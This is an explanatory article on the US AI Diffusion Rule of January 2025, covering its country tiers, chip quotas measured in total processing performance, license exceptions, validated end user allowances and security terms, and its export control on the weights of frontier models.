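# The AI Diffusion Rule: tiered access to AI chips and export controls on model weights

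## How the United States controlled AI chips before 2025

The AI Diffusion Rule was a United States regulation on the export of advanced AI chips and the most capable AI models. Its official title was "Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion", with "diffusion" meaning the spread of AI technology between countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, published it on 15 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. The rule required a licence to send advanced chips almost anywhere, set quotas for most countries, and offered larger allowances to data-centre companies that BIS had approved in advance. It also put the weights of some AI models under export control for the first time. BIS never enforced the rule because the Trump administration announced in May 2025, before exporters had to comply, that it would rescind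 it.

Nearly everything in the rule extended earlier policy. Some of its legal tools long predate AI, and the chip controls it expanded date from October 2022.

### Why chips

AI chips are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which do very large numbers of multiplications in parallel. Developers use thousands of them to train a large AI model, and use more to run it for customers.

A government that wants to influence who builds powerful AI could try to control the training data, the algorithms, the finished models or the hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual case for controlling the hardware. Large training runs need buildings and a great deal of electricity, so outsiders can detect them. A seller can withhold a chip from a particular buyer. Regulators can also count the arithmetic operations that chips perform, which gives them a rough measure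 of what a developer could build. Data, algorithms and trained models, by contrast, are files that anyone who obtains them can copy. BIS (2025) made the same point in the text of the Diffusion Rule, warning cloud companies that a model they helped a foreign customer train might well leave the country without a licence because of the "digital nature" of its parameters.

Ansari also describes a weakness in this argument. Export controls depend on someone being able to check what a buyer does with a chip after the sale, notice when a chip is passed on through a third country, and stop a barred company from renting the same computing power over the internet. The controls themselves don't provide any of these abilities, and much of what BIS did after 2022 was an attempt to make up for that.

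### Licences, exceptions and presumptions

BIS writes the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The regulations specify which items need a licence, and for which destinations and users. They apply when goods leave the United States, move from one foreign country to another (a "reexport"), or change hands inside a foreign country. A Dutch firm that bought a server legally may therefore need American permission to resell it.

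An exporter starts by finding the item's Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). In 3A090, the 3 stands for electronics and the A for physical equipment. A D in place of the A would mean software, and an E would mean technology, meaning technical know-how. Advanced AI chips fall under 3A090, and computers or circuit boards that contain them fall under 4A090. For the Diffusion Rule, BIS created 4E091 for model parameters, classifying them as technology rather than software.

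The EAR sort destination countries into lettered groups, and one country can belong to several. Country Group D:5, which matters most for chips, is the list of arms-embargoed countries and includes China and Russia. BIS does not choose its members freely. Morgan Lewis' *Navigating the New Export Maze* (2024), a law firm's note, records that Cyprus left the group, which changed the chip rules that applied to it, because the State Department had taken it off a list in its own arms-trade regulations. The chip controls name Macau separately and treat it like a D:5 country. They also consider where a company has its headquarters, so a Chinese firm's data centre in a third country counts as Chinese.

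Exporters can ship an item that requires a licence if BIS approves their application, and the outcome depends heavily on the review policy BIS has attached to the item and destination. Under a presumption of approval, BIS grants the application unless it finds a reason to refuse. Under a presumption of denial, it refuses unless the applicant can show why it should not. Case-by-case review has no presumption either way. For countries that had used up their quota, the Diffusion Rule added a "policy of denial", which left applicants no presumption to rebut. BIS can change a control's practical effect considerably by changing only the review policy. In January 2026, for instance, BIS (2026) moved certain chips bound for China, including Nvidia's H200, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, on stated conditions, though exporters still had to apply.

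Applying for a licence takes time and paperwork even when there is a presumption of approval. For advanced chips, the Diffusion Rule required applicants to attach a purchase order, and the licence would generally have lasted one year instead of the usual four.

A license exception lets an exporter ship without applying for a license if it meets stated conditions. For example, the Diffusion Rule's exception for close allies required the exporter to get a signed statement from the buyer and send it to BIS before making a large shipment. In the statement, the buyer promised, among other things, not to pass the chips to a company based outside the allied group without permission from BIS.

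### Goods made abroad, and knowledge that stays at home

American companies design many of the most advanced AI chips, but factories outside the United States make them. An ordinary export control would not apply to a chip shipped from a factory in Taiwan to a customer in China. The foreign direct product rule extends American law to some foreign-made goods because of the American tools or know-how used to make them.

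The version for AI chips has two conditions. The chip must be the direct product of listed American technology or software, or come from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. The seller must also know that the chip is going to a destination the rule covers. When both conditions are met, a foundry needs an American licence, even if neither it nor its customer is American. In 2022 the covered destination was China. The Diffusion Rule extended coverage to the whole world and added a parallel rule for AI models trained abroad on controlled chips.

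The EAR also apply inside the United States. If a company shows controlled technology to a foreign national in California, the law treats this as an export to that person's country, a "deemed export". Someone who works beside a controlled chip receives no technology, so deemed exports matter little for finished hardware. They matter far more once model parameters count as technology, because AI companies employ many foreign engineers. BIS therefore waived the deemed export requirement for permanent employees of companies headquartered in the United States or a listed ally.

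Those parameters, often many billions of numbers adjusted during training until the model performs well, are called model weights. Anyone who has them can run and alter the model. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download, while developers of closed-weight models keep them private and sell access over the internet. Before January 2025, no ECCN was written specifically for either kind. The new ECCN, 4E091, applied only to the most advanced closed-weight models, and BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) stated that open-weight models remained free of control.

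### Counting chip power

Chips differ so much in speed that a quota of "10,000 chips" would mean little. BIS counts in total processing performance, or TPP. The formula stands in the technical notes to ECCN 3A090, and Compute Law Blog restates it:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, added up over all the processing units on the chip.

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions, that the chip can perform each second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, and the formula begins with a 2 to count both steps. The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number that the chip multiplies. Multiplying by it makes scores comparable across bit lengths, so a chip that performs twice as many 8-bit as 16-bit operations per second gets the same score for both.

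Nvidia's H100, a standard chip for AI data centres when BIS wrote the rule, makes a convenient unit. According to Lockwood, in *peak FLOPS*, an H100 has 528 of the circuits that do this work, called tensor cores, and each performs 512 multiply-accumulates per clock tick on 16-bit numbers. At 1.83 billion ticks a second, the sum runs as follows:

- 528 × 512 = 270,336 multiply-accumulates per tick
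- 270,336 × 1.83 billion = about 495 trillion a second, so MacTOPS is about 495
- 2 × 495 × 16 = about 15,800 TPP, or roughly 16,000

Nvidia also advertises a speed twice as high, which assumes that half of the numbers are zeros and the chip can skip them. The figure of 16,000 does not rely on that assumption.

An H100 has a TPP of about 16,000, so a million TPP equals about 63 chips and a billion about 63,000. The government evidently used the same rate. A White House document described the Diffusion Rule's exemption for small orders, up to 26.9 million TPP, as roughly 1,700 advanced GPUs, and the rule's basic country quota of 790 million TPP as 50,000. Both work out to about 15,800 TPP per chip. Because a faster chip uses up more of a quota, a given allowance covers fewer chips as the hardware improves.

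The same H100 figures show why the number of chips is worth controlling. The Diffusion Rule's control on model weights began at 10^26 training operations. One H100 running at its peak 16-bit speed would need about 3,200 years to perform that many. Finishing in three months would take about 13,000 H100s, and more in practice, because real training runs fall short of peak speed.

A company could get around a limit on TPP alone by wiring together many small chips, each under the limit. In October 2023 BIS therefore added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A small chip with a low TPP can still have a high performance density.

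### From China to the whole world

The controls on AI chips began on 7 October 2022, when BIS (2022) restricted the sale to China of advanced chips, computers containing them, and items for Chinese supercomputers. The rule created ECCNs 3A090 and 4A090, added controls on chipmaking equipment, and came with two new foreign direct product rules. BIS cited China's military modernisation, weapons design and mass surveillance as its reasons. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) rewrote the technical limits and extended the licence requirement to many more countries by adding groups D:1 and D:4 to D:5, except for countries that also appear on either of two lists of close partners. The purpose was to stop China from getting round the controls, so BIS presumed approval for the added countries and denial for D:5, Macau and companies based there. In principle, a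 buyer in one of the added countries could still get any number of chips if the exporter applied for a licence and nothing in the application suggested a link to China.

In October 2024 BIS extended its validated end user programme, which lets suppliers ship to companies it has vetted in advance without a separate licence for each order, to data centres. This gave foreign data centres a way to avoid the new licensing queue. In December BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on, and more kinds of chipmaking equipment. It also extended the reach of American law over foreign-made equipment. The target was again China, specifically its effort to build a chip industry that needs no foreign suppliers. By then companies had been complaining about the controls'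 complexity for two years. One commenter on the 2022 rule had told BIS that only a small group of specialists could fully understand it. BIS disagreed at the time, but in the December rule it conceded that finely calibrated controls tend to be more complex than broad ones.

### The rule's aims and dates

The Diffusion Rule kept the concern with China and added a concern about malicious actors anywhere. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) cited American intelligence and homeland-security assessments that advanced models could help people without expertise make chemical or biological weapons, and could support cyberattacks and mass surveillance. BIS wanted to keep such models from malicious actors while letting responsible foreign buyers have them, along with the large clusters of chips needed for training. It therefore offered access to companies and countries "willing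 to abide by certain safety and security mitigations."

The White House stated an economic aim more openly. It wrote that the United States should not "offshore this critical technology" and that the world's AI should run "on American rails". Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, said the rule would keep the infrastructure for training the most advanced models in the United States and closely allied countries. These goals are in tension, because running the world's AI on American technology requires selling many chips abroad, while keeping the most advanced training in those countries requires limiting how many chips go to any one place. The administration tried to achieve both goals with the quotas.

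The AI Diffusion Rule was an interim final rule, which takes legal effect before the public has commented on it. BIS had used the same form for the chip controls since 2022. The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but exporters did not have to comply until 15 May, which was also the deadline for comments. According to BIS's *Advanced Compute Resources* page, the later date was 120 days from publication. A few security terms, covering the protection of data centres, safeguards for model weights and the vetting of staff, did not apply until 15 January 2026.

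The diffusion rule gave exporters more time to comply than earlier controls had. When commenters on the 2022 controls asked for more notice, BIS answered that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment, and it allowed thirty days for most of the 2023 rule. This time BIS reasoned that a fast-moving industry needed time to study and respond to new worldwide duties. The delay also left enforcement to the next administration. On 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) reports that BIS also told its enforcement officials not to apply it.

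## Country tiers and chip quotas

Under the Diffusion Rule, an exporter of AI chips had to know how powerful the chips were, which country they were going to, how many the buyer had already received, and where the buyer's parent company had its headquarters. Depending on these facts, the exporter could ship once the buyer had signed a statement, apply for a licence that BIS would normally grant, or expect a refusal.

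### A licence for every destination

BIS extended the licence requirement for the most powerful chips from the country groups listed in 2023 to any destination worldwide. The new requirement applied to ECCN 3A090.a, the stronger of two classes of chip, and to boards and computers containing those chips. A chip belonged to this class if its TPP was at least 4,800, or if its TPP was at least 1,600 and its performance density at least 5.92. An H100, with a TPP of about 16,000, was far above the 4,800 threshold. Weaker chips, under 3A090.b, kept the narrower licence requirement of 2023.

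In practice, the worldwide licence requirement applied to data-centre chips. Some gaming cards are powerful enough to count as 3A090.a, but BIS let sellers ship them without a licence under an older exception, License Exception Advanced Computing Authorized. The Diffusion Rule widened that exception to every country except arms-embargoed countries and Macau.

BIS said it applied the rule worldwide partly because Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries with no licence requirement. It also wanted to see where large numbers of chips were going and who would use them. It had imposed the 2022 and 2023 controls because it judged that even a few advanced chips could help certain foreign militaries. For the rest of the world, BIS worried about quantities large enough to train the most advanced models, so most of the new provisions depended on running totals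 of TPP. It did not expect to examine every sale, and estimated that the whole rule would add about 800 submissions.

### Three groups of countries

Commentators soon sorted countries into Tier 1, Tier 2 and Tier 3, but the regulation uses country lists and never the word "tier". Only the Tier 1 list was new. It contains Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Tier 3 was the existing Country Group D:5 plus Macau. Tier 2 was all other countries, about 120 according to *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*, an entry in Digital Policy Alert's tracker of digital regulation.

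BIS said it chose the Tier 1 countries because their governments had taken measures to stop advanced technology from being passed on to others, and because their business environment would encourage firms to use advanced AI in ways that served the common interests of the United States and its allies. It did not give reasons for individual countries. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in Tier 1. Poland, Portugal and Greece, all members of NATO, fell into Tier 2, as did Israel, India, Singapore and Switzerland.

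BIS considered both a chip's destination and where the buyer, or its ultimate parent company, had its headquarters. It had applied the headquarters test to companies from D:5 countries and Macau since 2023. The Diffusion Rule extended the test to companies from Tier 2, so it treated the German subsidiary of a Brazilian company differently from a German-owned company.

The table shows how the two tests combined for data-centre chips. It leaves out small orders, chips on their way through factories, and the data-centre companies that BIS approved in advance as "validated end users", because separate rules covered each of these.

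| Buyer's headquarters | Chips going to Tier 1 | Chips going to Tier 2 | Chips going to Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | No licence needed (License Exception AIA) | Licence, presumption of approval | Licence, presumption of denial |
| Tier 2 | Licence, presumption of approval | Licence, presumption of approval until the country's allocation ran out | Licence, presumption of denial |
| Tier 3 | Licence, presumption of denial | Licence, presumption of denial | Licence, presumption of denial |

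### Buyers in allied countries

Companies located and headquartered in Tier 1 could receive any number of chips under License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA). The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) described this as "no restrictions" on sales to 18 allies and partners. BIS more cautiously described it as "minimal changes", because the exception came with conditions.

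The main condition was the signed statement from the buyer, the company that would own the chips. The buyer promised not to pass the chips outside Tier 1, and not to rent them without BIS's permission to a company from outside Tier 1 that wanted to train a model covered by the new control on weights. An exporter who only sold hardware would have had no say over such rentals. One statement per buyer was enough, but the exporter had to tell the buyer in writing with every shipment that the chips were shipped under AIA.

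The exporter had to file the statement with BIS only if the buyer's cumulative total reached 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s. A sentence near the start of the exception seems to require filing every statement, but the reporting paragraph limits the duty to these large buyers. BIS did not explain the figure. It is somewhat above the 13,000 H100s that could reach the threshold for the control on model weights in three months, so BIS would have learned of allied buyers at roughly the point where they could train a model covered by that control.

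### Small orders

License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP) let a buyer outside Tier 3 receive up to 26.9 million TPP per calendar year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. These chips did not count against any country's quota. The limit covered shipments from all sellers to the whole corporate group, so a company could not raise its allowance by splitting orders among subsidiaries or suppliers.

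A seller could not know what other sellers had shipped, so the rule required the buyer to certify, before the first chip left, that the order would not put the buyer over the annual limit. The exporter had to send BIS a copy of the certification within 30 days of the shipment, and had to notify BIS before any shipment of 3.2 million TPP, about 200 H100s. A buyer that reached the limit also had to report it.

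The exception covered only direct sales from abroad, not sales through distributors or transfers inside a country. A university that normally bought its servers from a local reseller would have had to order them from another country or have the reseller apply for a licence. A Tier 1 owner could count its chips against the allowance of whoever operated them. An American company could thus have kept ownership of machines that a hospital in Kenya ran, and used the hospital's allowance instead of its own.

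From 2025 to 2027, one buyer could have received 80.7 million TPP through LPP, or about 5,100 H100s. Ten such buyers in one country would have received slightly more than the country's entire quota, and none of their chips would have counted against it. BIS could accept this because it saw the danger in large clusters, and it described the LPP quantities as "well below the amount necessary to train the most advanced AI models". The ten buyers could not have used LPP to pool their chips under one owner, because it did not cover transfers inside a country.

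Companies could use the new exceptions immediately, before the May compliance date. BIS explained on its question-and-answer page, *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, that this would benefit companies able to move quickly. By 29 January, LPP shipments had their own code in the government's electronic export filing system (*NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C75*, 2025).

### The country allocation

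A Tier 2 buyer that wanted more than 1,700 H100s in a year, and had no approval as a validated end user, needed a licence. BIS would presume approval until the chips licensed to that country reached 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s. All licensed buyers in a country shared this total, though Defense One (2025) reported it as 50,000 GPUs per country for organisations "outside the trusted framework", which could suggest an allowance for each organisation. Every Tier 2 country had the same total, so India and Malta could each license about 50,000 H100s.

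The 790 million covered the whole period from 2025 to 2027. BIS did not renew it each year. The count worked as follows:

- Chips that BIS licensed to the country from 2025 onwards counted, whether the buyer was a local company or the subsidiary of a foreign one.
- Chips that arrived before 2025 did not count, and neither did LPP shipments, chips passing through factories under the manufacturing exception, or chips that validated end users received.
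- Chips that broke, went missing, or left through relocation or resale stopped counting.

BIS called this a limit on the "installed base", meaning the chips in place in a country, but it measured the total by adding up licences. This helps explain why it required purchase orders, which it said it would use to keep the tally, and limited licences to one year. The two requirements would also have made it harder for a company to reserve part of a country's allocation for chips it might never buy. BIS promised to publish the totals on a dashboard, so anyone could see how much of its allocation each country had left.

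Once licences had used up the allocation, BIS would review further applications under a policy of denial. It planned to reconsider the allocations every year with the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, and set none for the years after 2027.

If one company had obtained a country's entire allocation of 790 million TPP, it could in principle have trained a model large enough to fall under the control on weights. The allocation equals about 50,000 H100s, which at their peak 16-bit speed would reach the control's threshold of 10^26 operations in about 23 days, though real training is slower. BIS said that the policy would let buyers in these countries develop "any AI models short of the frontier", but the allocation would have held a country back from the frontier only if several buyers shared it or the frontier moved on. BIS expected the frontier to move, observing that leading developers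 were increasing the computing power behind their largest models several times over each year. The allocation was to stay fixed until the end of 2027.

### Raising the allocation by agreement

A Tier 2 government could obtain up to twice the standard allocation, for a total of 1.58 billion TPP (about 100,000 H100s), by giving the United States assurances that it would protect the chips in line with American national security interests. BIS would then add the country to a separate list, which was empty when the rule was published.

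The State and Commerce Departments were to lead the negotiations. A company could also prompt them by stating in its licence application that it wanted more chips than the allocation allowed and naming the foreign officials whom Washington should contact. The regulation refers only to national security assurances and does not specify what a government had to promise, though Defense One's summary mentions policies on export control, clean energy and technology security. A country on the second list gained only a larger allocation. Its companies still could not use AIA, which remained limited to Tier 1.

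The rule set allocations by country, but much of its pressure was on companies. BIS wrote that the limits would encourage buyers to meet the security conditions for validated end user status. An approved data-centre company received a separate allowance, so it no longer had to compete with other buyers for the country's 50,000 chips.

### Chips in factories and warehouses

Many AI chips pass through several countries before they reach a customer. Under a worldwide licence requirement, each of these movements would have needed a licence and used up some of a country's allocation, even if the chips stayed for only a few weeks. BIS therefore created License Exception Advanced Compute Manufacturing (ACM). It let private companies outside Tier 3 receive chips for development, production or storage without a licence, as long as the finished products were for customers outside Tier 3. BIS said the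 exception built on a temporary licence from October 2023 that had served the same purpose.

ACM did not cover companies that a non-US government owned outright or controlled, or companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Tier 3. Companies that received the chips could not use them to train models. Because ACM shipments did not count toward the country totals, exporters had to be able to account for the chips entering and leaving each facility, so that no one could secretly turn a warehouse into a data centre. They had to update these records at least every six months.

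The exception covered chips only until they moved on to a final user, and the seller needed separate authorization for that transfer. For example, a server maker in Malaysia could have shipped a finished machine to a Japanese company under AIA, but LPP would not have covered a sale to a Malaysian university, because the machine would already have been in Malaysia.

Within days, BIS issued a separate rule on due diligence that amended two of the new exceptions, according to DLA Piper's *Commerce Department unveils new rules on responsible diffusion of artificial intelligence technology* (2025).

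### Arms-embargoed countries

For Tier 3 the rule left the existing policy in place. BIS presumed denial for orders of any size, so there was no quota, and License Exceptions AIA, LPP and ACM were unavailable. Sellers could still use the older License Exception Notified Advanced Computing for certain chips not designed or marketed for data centres. They had to notify BIS at least 25 days before a planned export. The Diffusion Rule added questions about the chip's memory bandwidth, the licences the buyer had received in the past year, and whether the chips would end up in a cluster. BIS expected the extra information to speed up its reviews.

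As before, the presumption of denial also applied to Tier 3 companies' operations in other countries. For the strongest chips, the Diffusion Rule moved this older license requirement, based on a company's headquarters, into the same paragraph as the new worldwide requirement. Because of this move, when BIS decided not to enforce the new requirement, it was unclear whether the older one was suspended too. BIS confirmed in 2026 that the older requirement had not been suspended, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

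### Three buyers in one country

Three hypothetical orders from Portugal illustrate how the routes worked together. Suppose the rule had taken full effect and the buyers had placed their orders in 2026, before any of the country's allocation had been used. A private university wants 500 H100s for research, a Portuguese cloud company wants 20,000, and the Portuguese subsidiary of a German company wants 25,000. The table counts each H100 as 15,800 TPP.

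| Buyer and order | Size in TPP | Route | Left of Portugal's allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| University, 500 H100s | 7.9 million | LPP, no licence | 790 million (50,000 H100s) |
| Portuguese cloud company, 20,000 H100s | 316 million | Licence, presumption of approval within the allocation | 474 million (30,000 H100s) |
| Subsidiary of a German company, 25,000 H100s | 395 million | Licence, presumption of approval because of the German parent | 79 million (5,000 H100s) |

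The university has the simplest process. Its exporter notifies BIS before shipping, because the order exceeds 3.2 million TPP, and submits the university's certificate afterwards. The rules might have been less clear for a state university, because LPP counts chips by the "ultimate parent entity" that owns them and does not specify whether all the public bodies of one state would share a single allowance.

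The German company cannot use AIA for its Portuguese subsidiary because, for chips, that exception requires both a Tier 1 headquarters and a Tier 1 location. (The rules for model weights were looser on this point.) The subsidiary therefore applies for a licence, and its 25,000 chips use up half of Portugal's allocation even though its parent is headquartered in a Tier 1 country.

If the cloud company applies for another 10,000 H100s, only 5,000 fit under the allocation, and BIS would refuse the rest. The outcome is less clear if the German subsidiary applies for another 10,000 instead. BIS's introduction to the rule gave applicants headquartered in Tier 1 a presumption of approval and mentioned no ceiling. One paragraph of the regulation does the same, but the next applies the allocation to all exports to a country outside Tier 1, whoever the buyer is. Under the introduction's reading, the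 German company could keep receiving licences after its own orders had used up the quota for Portuguese firms.

The cloud company's best option would have been to become a national validated end user. Its later purchases would then have counted against its own allowance in Portugal, as a similar example in BIS's questions and answers shows. Portugal could also have negotiated a doubled allocation. That would have left 869 million TPP after the first three orders, enough for another 55,000 H100s, and BIS would have presumed approval for the cloud company's entire second order.

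## Approved data-centre companies and their allowances

The Portuguese cloud company in that example could have avoided the country allocation by getting BIS's approval as a validated end user (VEU). An approved company received chips without a licence for each order, and its chips did not count against any country's total. In return, it had to limit where it put the chips and meet security requirements that covered, among other things, the windows of its server rooms and the work history of its staff.

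The Diffusion Rule split BIS's existing VEU programme for data centres in two. Universal status (UVEU) gave a company from a Tier 1 country a single approval for data centres anywhere outside Tier 3. National status (NVEU) covered one country per approval, and companies from both Tier 1 and Tier 2 countries could apply for it.

The company that owned the chips had to apply for either status, and if a different company operated them, the operator needed its own approval. BIS noted that one firm may own a data centre's building, another may guard it, and a third may own or run the computers. If the applicant could not itself vouch that a condition was met, it had to name the firm that could and get that firm's written assurance. A cloud company that rented space in a data centre would presumably have needed its landlord's written assurance about the guards.

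### Universal status and its percentage limits

A company could apply for UVEU status if it, or its ultimate parent, had its headquarters in Tier 1. The regulation committed BIS to decide complete applications within 30 days, "as appropriate". It also barred BIS from making an original approval depend on anything beyond supplement no. 10 to part 748 of the EAR, which listed what approved companies had to promise.

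An approved company could build new sites without applying again, but it had to notify BIS 180 days before the first chips went to each one. It also had to give 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries or building in a country it had not mentioned before. BIS could respond by requiring a licence or setting extra conditions for entering the country.

The limits on a UVEU were shares of its own computing power:

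- It could place no more than 25% outside Tier 1.
- It could place no more than 7% in any single country outside Tier 1.
- If it had its headquarters in the United States, it could place no more than 50% outside the United States.

Each percentage is a share of the total TPP of the chips in the stronger class, 3A090.a, that the corporate group owned, including parents and subsidiaries. BIS accepted that American developers might need large clusters abroad to keep their lead, and might need to store models there to serve foreign customers well.

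Take an American cloud company that owns one million H100s, or other chips of the same total power, about 15.8 billion TPP.

| Location | Limit | H100s |
|---|---|---|
| United States | At least 50% | At least 500,000 |
| All other countries together | At most 50% | At most 500,000 |
| All Tier 2 countries together | At most 25% | At most 250,000 |
| Any one Tier 2 country | At most 7% | At most 70,000 |

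The Tier 2 chips also count towards the limit on chips abroad. If the company puts 250,000 in Tier 2, it can put up to another 250,000 in Britain, Japan and the other foreign Tier 1 countries. It must also spread those Tier 2 chips over at least four countries, because three countries at the 7% limit could hold only 210,000.

Once the company reached its limit in one country, it could add chips there only by increasing its worldwide total. To place 100,000 H100s in India, it needed about 1.43 million worldwide, with at least 714,000 of those in the United States. An American company with half of its chips abroad had to add one in the United States for each one it added elsewhere.

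The percentage limits favoured large companies. A Canadian firm that owned 100,000 H100s could have placed only 7,000 of them in any one Tier 2 country as a UVEU, so national status would have been much more useful to it.

### National status and its rising allowance

BIS opened NVEU status to companies headquartered anywhere outside Tier 3, so a Canadian firm could have applied as well as a Portuguese or Indian one. A company needed a separate approval for each country where it wanted to operate. BIS could attach extra requirements to an NVEU's original approval, depending on the country's risks. For a UVEU, it could add conditions only later, when the company moved chips or entered a new country.

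The regulation is inconsistent about whether foreign governments had to be involved. Under its section on applications, BIS "may" seek assurances from the host government before granting NVEU status, but Supplement No. 10 makes an arrangement between the two governments a condition of eligibility for Tier 2 companies. On the stricter reading, a Malaysian company could not have qualified until Malaysia had made such an arrangement with the United States, however secure the company's data centres were.

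Each NVEU had a separate TPP allowance for each country, and the allowance rose over time. The H100 column below converts the allowances at 15,825 TPP per chip. Every allowance equals exactly a round number of H100s, so BIS evidently drew up the schedule in chips and then converted it to TPP. The last column compares the allowance with the ordinary country allocation of 790 million TPP.

| Period | Allowance in TPP, per company and country | In H100s | Multiple of the country allocation |
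|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, first quarter | 633,000,000 | 40,000 | 0.8 |
| 2025, second quarter | 949,500,000 | 60,000 | 1.2 |
| 2025, third quarter | 1,266,000,000 | 80,000 | 1.6 |
| 2025, fourth quarter | 1,582,500,000 | 100,000 | 2.0 |
| 2026, first quarter | 1,899,000,000 | 120,000 | 2.4 |
| 2026, second quarter | 2,690,250,000 | 170,000 | 3.4 |
| 2026, third quarter | 3,481,500,000 | 220,000 | 4.4 |
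| 2026, fourth quarter | 4,272,750,000 | 270,000 | 5.4 |
| 2027, all year | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 | 6.4 |

Each figure is the maximum number of chips a company could have in place during that period. A company that had reached 100,000 H100s at the end of 2025 could therefore have added 20,000 in the first quarter of 2026. Lost, broken and resold chips no longer counted, as with the country allocation.

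BIS based the schedule on the cluster sizes it expected developers to need for the largest models, and set the allowances about 12 months, or one generation, behind those needs. The 2027 figure therefore implies that BIS expected the leading developers to be training on about 320,000 H100s at some point in 2026.

An NVEU's allowance was smaller than the country allocation only in the first quarter of 2025. By the third quarter of 2026, the Portuguese cloud company could have held 220,000 H100s as an NVEU. Under licences, all of Portugal could have imported only 50,000 by the end of 2027, or 100,000 if its government had negotiated the doubled allocation. BIS also allowed several NVEUs in one country, each with a full allowance, so five of them could have installed 1.6 million H100s in 2027 without using any of the country's allocation. For a country that wanted a large AI industry, the number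 of companies BIS approved would have mattered far more than the allocation.

National status also allowed all but very large companies more chips in a single country than universal status did. The American company with one million H100s could have put 70,000 in Portugal, fewer than an NVEU could have had there from the third quarter of 2025. To match an NVEU's 2027 allowance under the 7% limit, it would have had to own about 4.6 million H100s. Universal status, however, would have spared it from applying separately for each country and possibly from waiting for a government agreement there.

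### Owners, partners and suppliers

Both kinds of company made nearly the same promises, which supplement no. 10 lists in 19 paragraphs. Most of these promises also bound the company's parents and subsidiaries.

An applicant needed a record of meeting security standards at large data centres, obeying American export law and respecting human rights, or a credible plan for doing so. It could not have ties, including joint research, to any "military end user" or "military-intelligence end user", as the EAR define those terms.

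The supply-chain terms targeted Chinese equipment. The company had to show that it no longer depended on advanced chips or advanced networking equipment from makers headquartered in Tier 3, or on equipment and services that the US Federal Communications Commission lists as security risks. For example, a cloud company that relied on Huawei's AI processors alongside Nvidia's would not have qualified.

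The company also had to follow the American rules on outbound investment, which restrict Americans from investing in certain Chinese technology firms. An Indian NVEU, for example, would have had to treat its investments in China as if it were based in the United States. The company also had to tell BIS about joint ventures with Tier 3 companies.

The company also had to report stakes in it, or loans to it, held by Tier 3 companies or by people and firms on American blacklists. If its shares traded mainly on a Tier 1 exchange, it could leave out investments below 1% or $1 million, whichever was lower. For a firm worth $100 billion, the $1 million limit is 0.001% of its value.

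BIS would also have examined whether anyone in Tier 3 owned, controlled or influenced the company, using the standards the US government applies to contractors with access to classified information.

### Buildings, networks and staff

Paragraph 14 set the basic security terms. The company's data centres had to meet the standards of FedRAMP High, the strictest general level in the programme that approves cloud services for US federal agencies, plus nine further controls from the government's catalogue of security measures. An outside assessor had to attest to this every year, and BIS could see the result. The assessor had to be accredited by FedRAMP and to have already certified another cloud provider at the High level.

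The same paragraph set physical security requirements for the data centres. Server areas could not have windows, and the site needed either round-the-clock guard patrols or a perimeter alarm system with a 15-minute response time. The company also had to be able to detect tampering with its hardware and software, and to have a procedure to prevent seizure of the chips. The supplement does not specify who might seize them, though a host government would be an obvious candidate.

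The company and the chip supplier also had to agree on a security plan for each stage of the chips' delivery, with checks on arrival, and report any theft, loss or tampering within 30 days. When the chips wore out, the company had to dispose of them in a way that BIS could verify.

Paragraph 18 required a vetting plan for anyone who entered the data centre or used its systems, with stricter rules for staff who could enter without an escort. The company had to exclude anyone who had worked for a government, intelligence service or military in Tier 3, or for an organisation on an American blacklist. People who had worked for any other company headquartered in Tier 3, such as a private Chinese software firm, could still be hired after additional vetting of their continuing ties. The company also needed a programme to detect employees who might steal or misuse what it held.

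Paragraphs 14, 15 and 18 did not apply until 15 January 2026, so an applicant in early 2025 only had to certify that it would comply with them by that date.

### Training for others, and the storage of weights

The NVEU allowances provided enough chips to train a model covered by the new control on weights. At peak 16-bit speed, 320,000 H100s would reach the control's threshold of 10^26 operations in less than four days. BIS had set the allowances a year behind the frontier, but an approved company could have run its chips for longer, so the supplement directly prohibited training such a model.

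Paragraph 7 barred approved companies from training any part of a model classified under ECCN 4E091 outside Tier 1 without BIS's permission, whether the model was their own or a customer's. They also could not rent out computing power for such training to a customer headquartered outside Tier 1, even from a data centre in Tier 1. The American cloud company could therefore have run a finished model on its 70,000 chips in Portugal, but would have had to train it elsewhere.

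Paragraph 7 permitted fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a task, as long as it took no more than 25% of the operations used to train the original. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, the limit was 2.5 × 10^25. The paragraph also allowed approved companies to let foreign customers use models over the internet and to rent them chips to run their own models. BIS would prohibit this only if it imposed equivalent restrictions on computers in the United States.

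Under paragraph 8, an approved company could store the weights of a controlled model in a Tier 1 country. It could store them in Tier 2 only if a company headquartered in Tier 1 owned or operated the facility, and the facility met paragraphs 14, 15 and 18. An Emirati NVEU could not have kept such weights in a data centre that it owned and ran itself in Abu Dhabi, though an American UVEU could have kept them in its own data centre there if the facility met those paragraphs.

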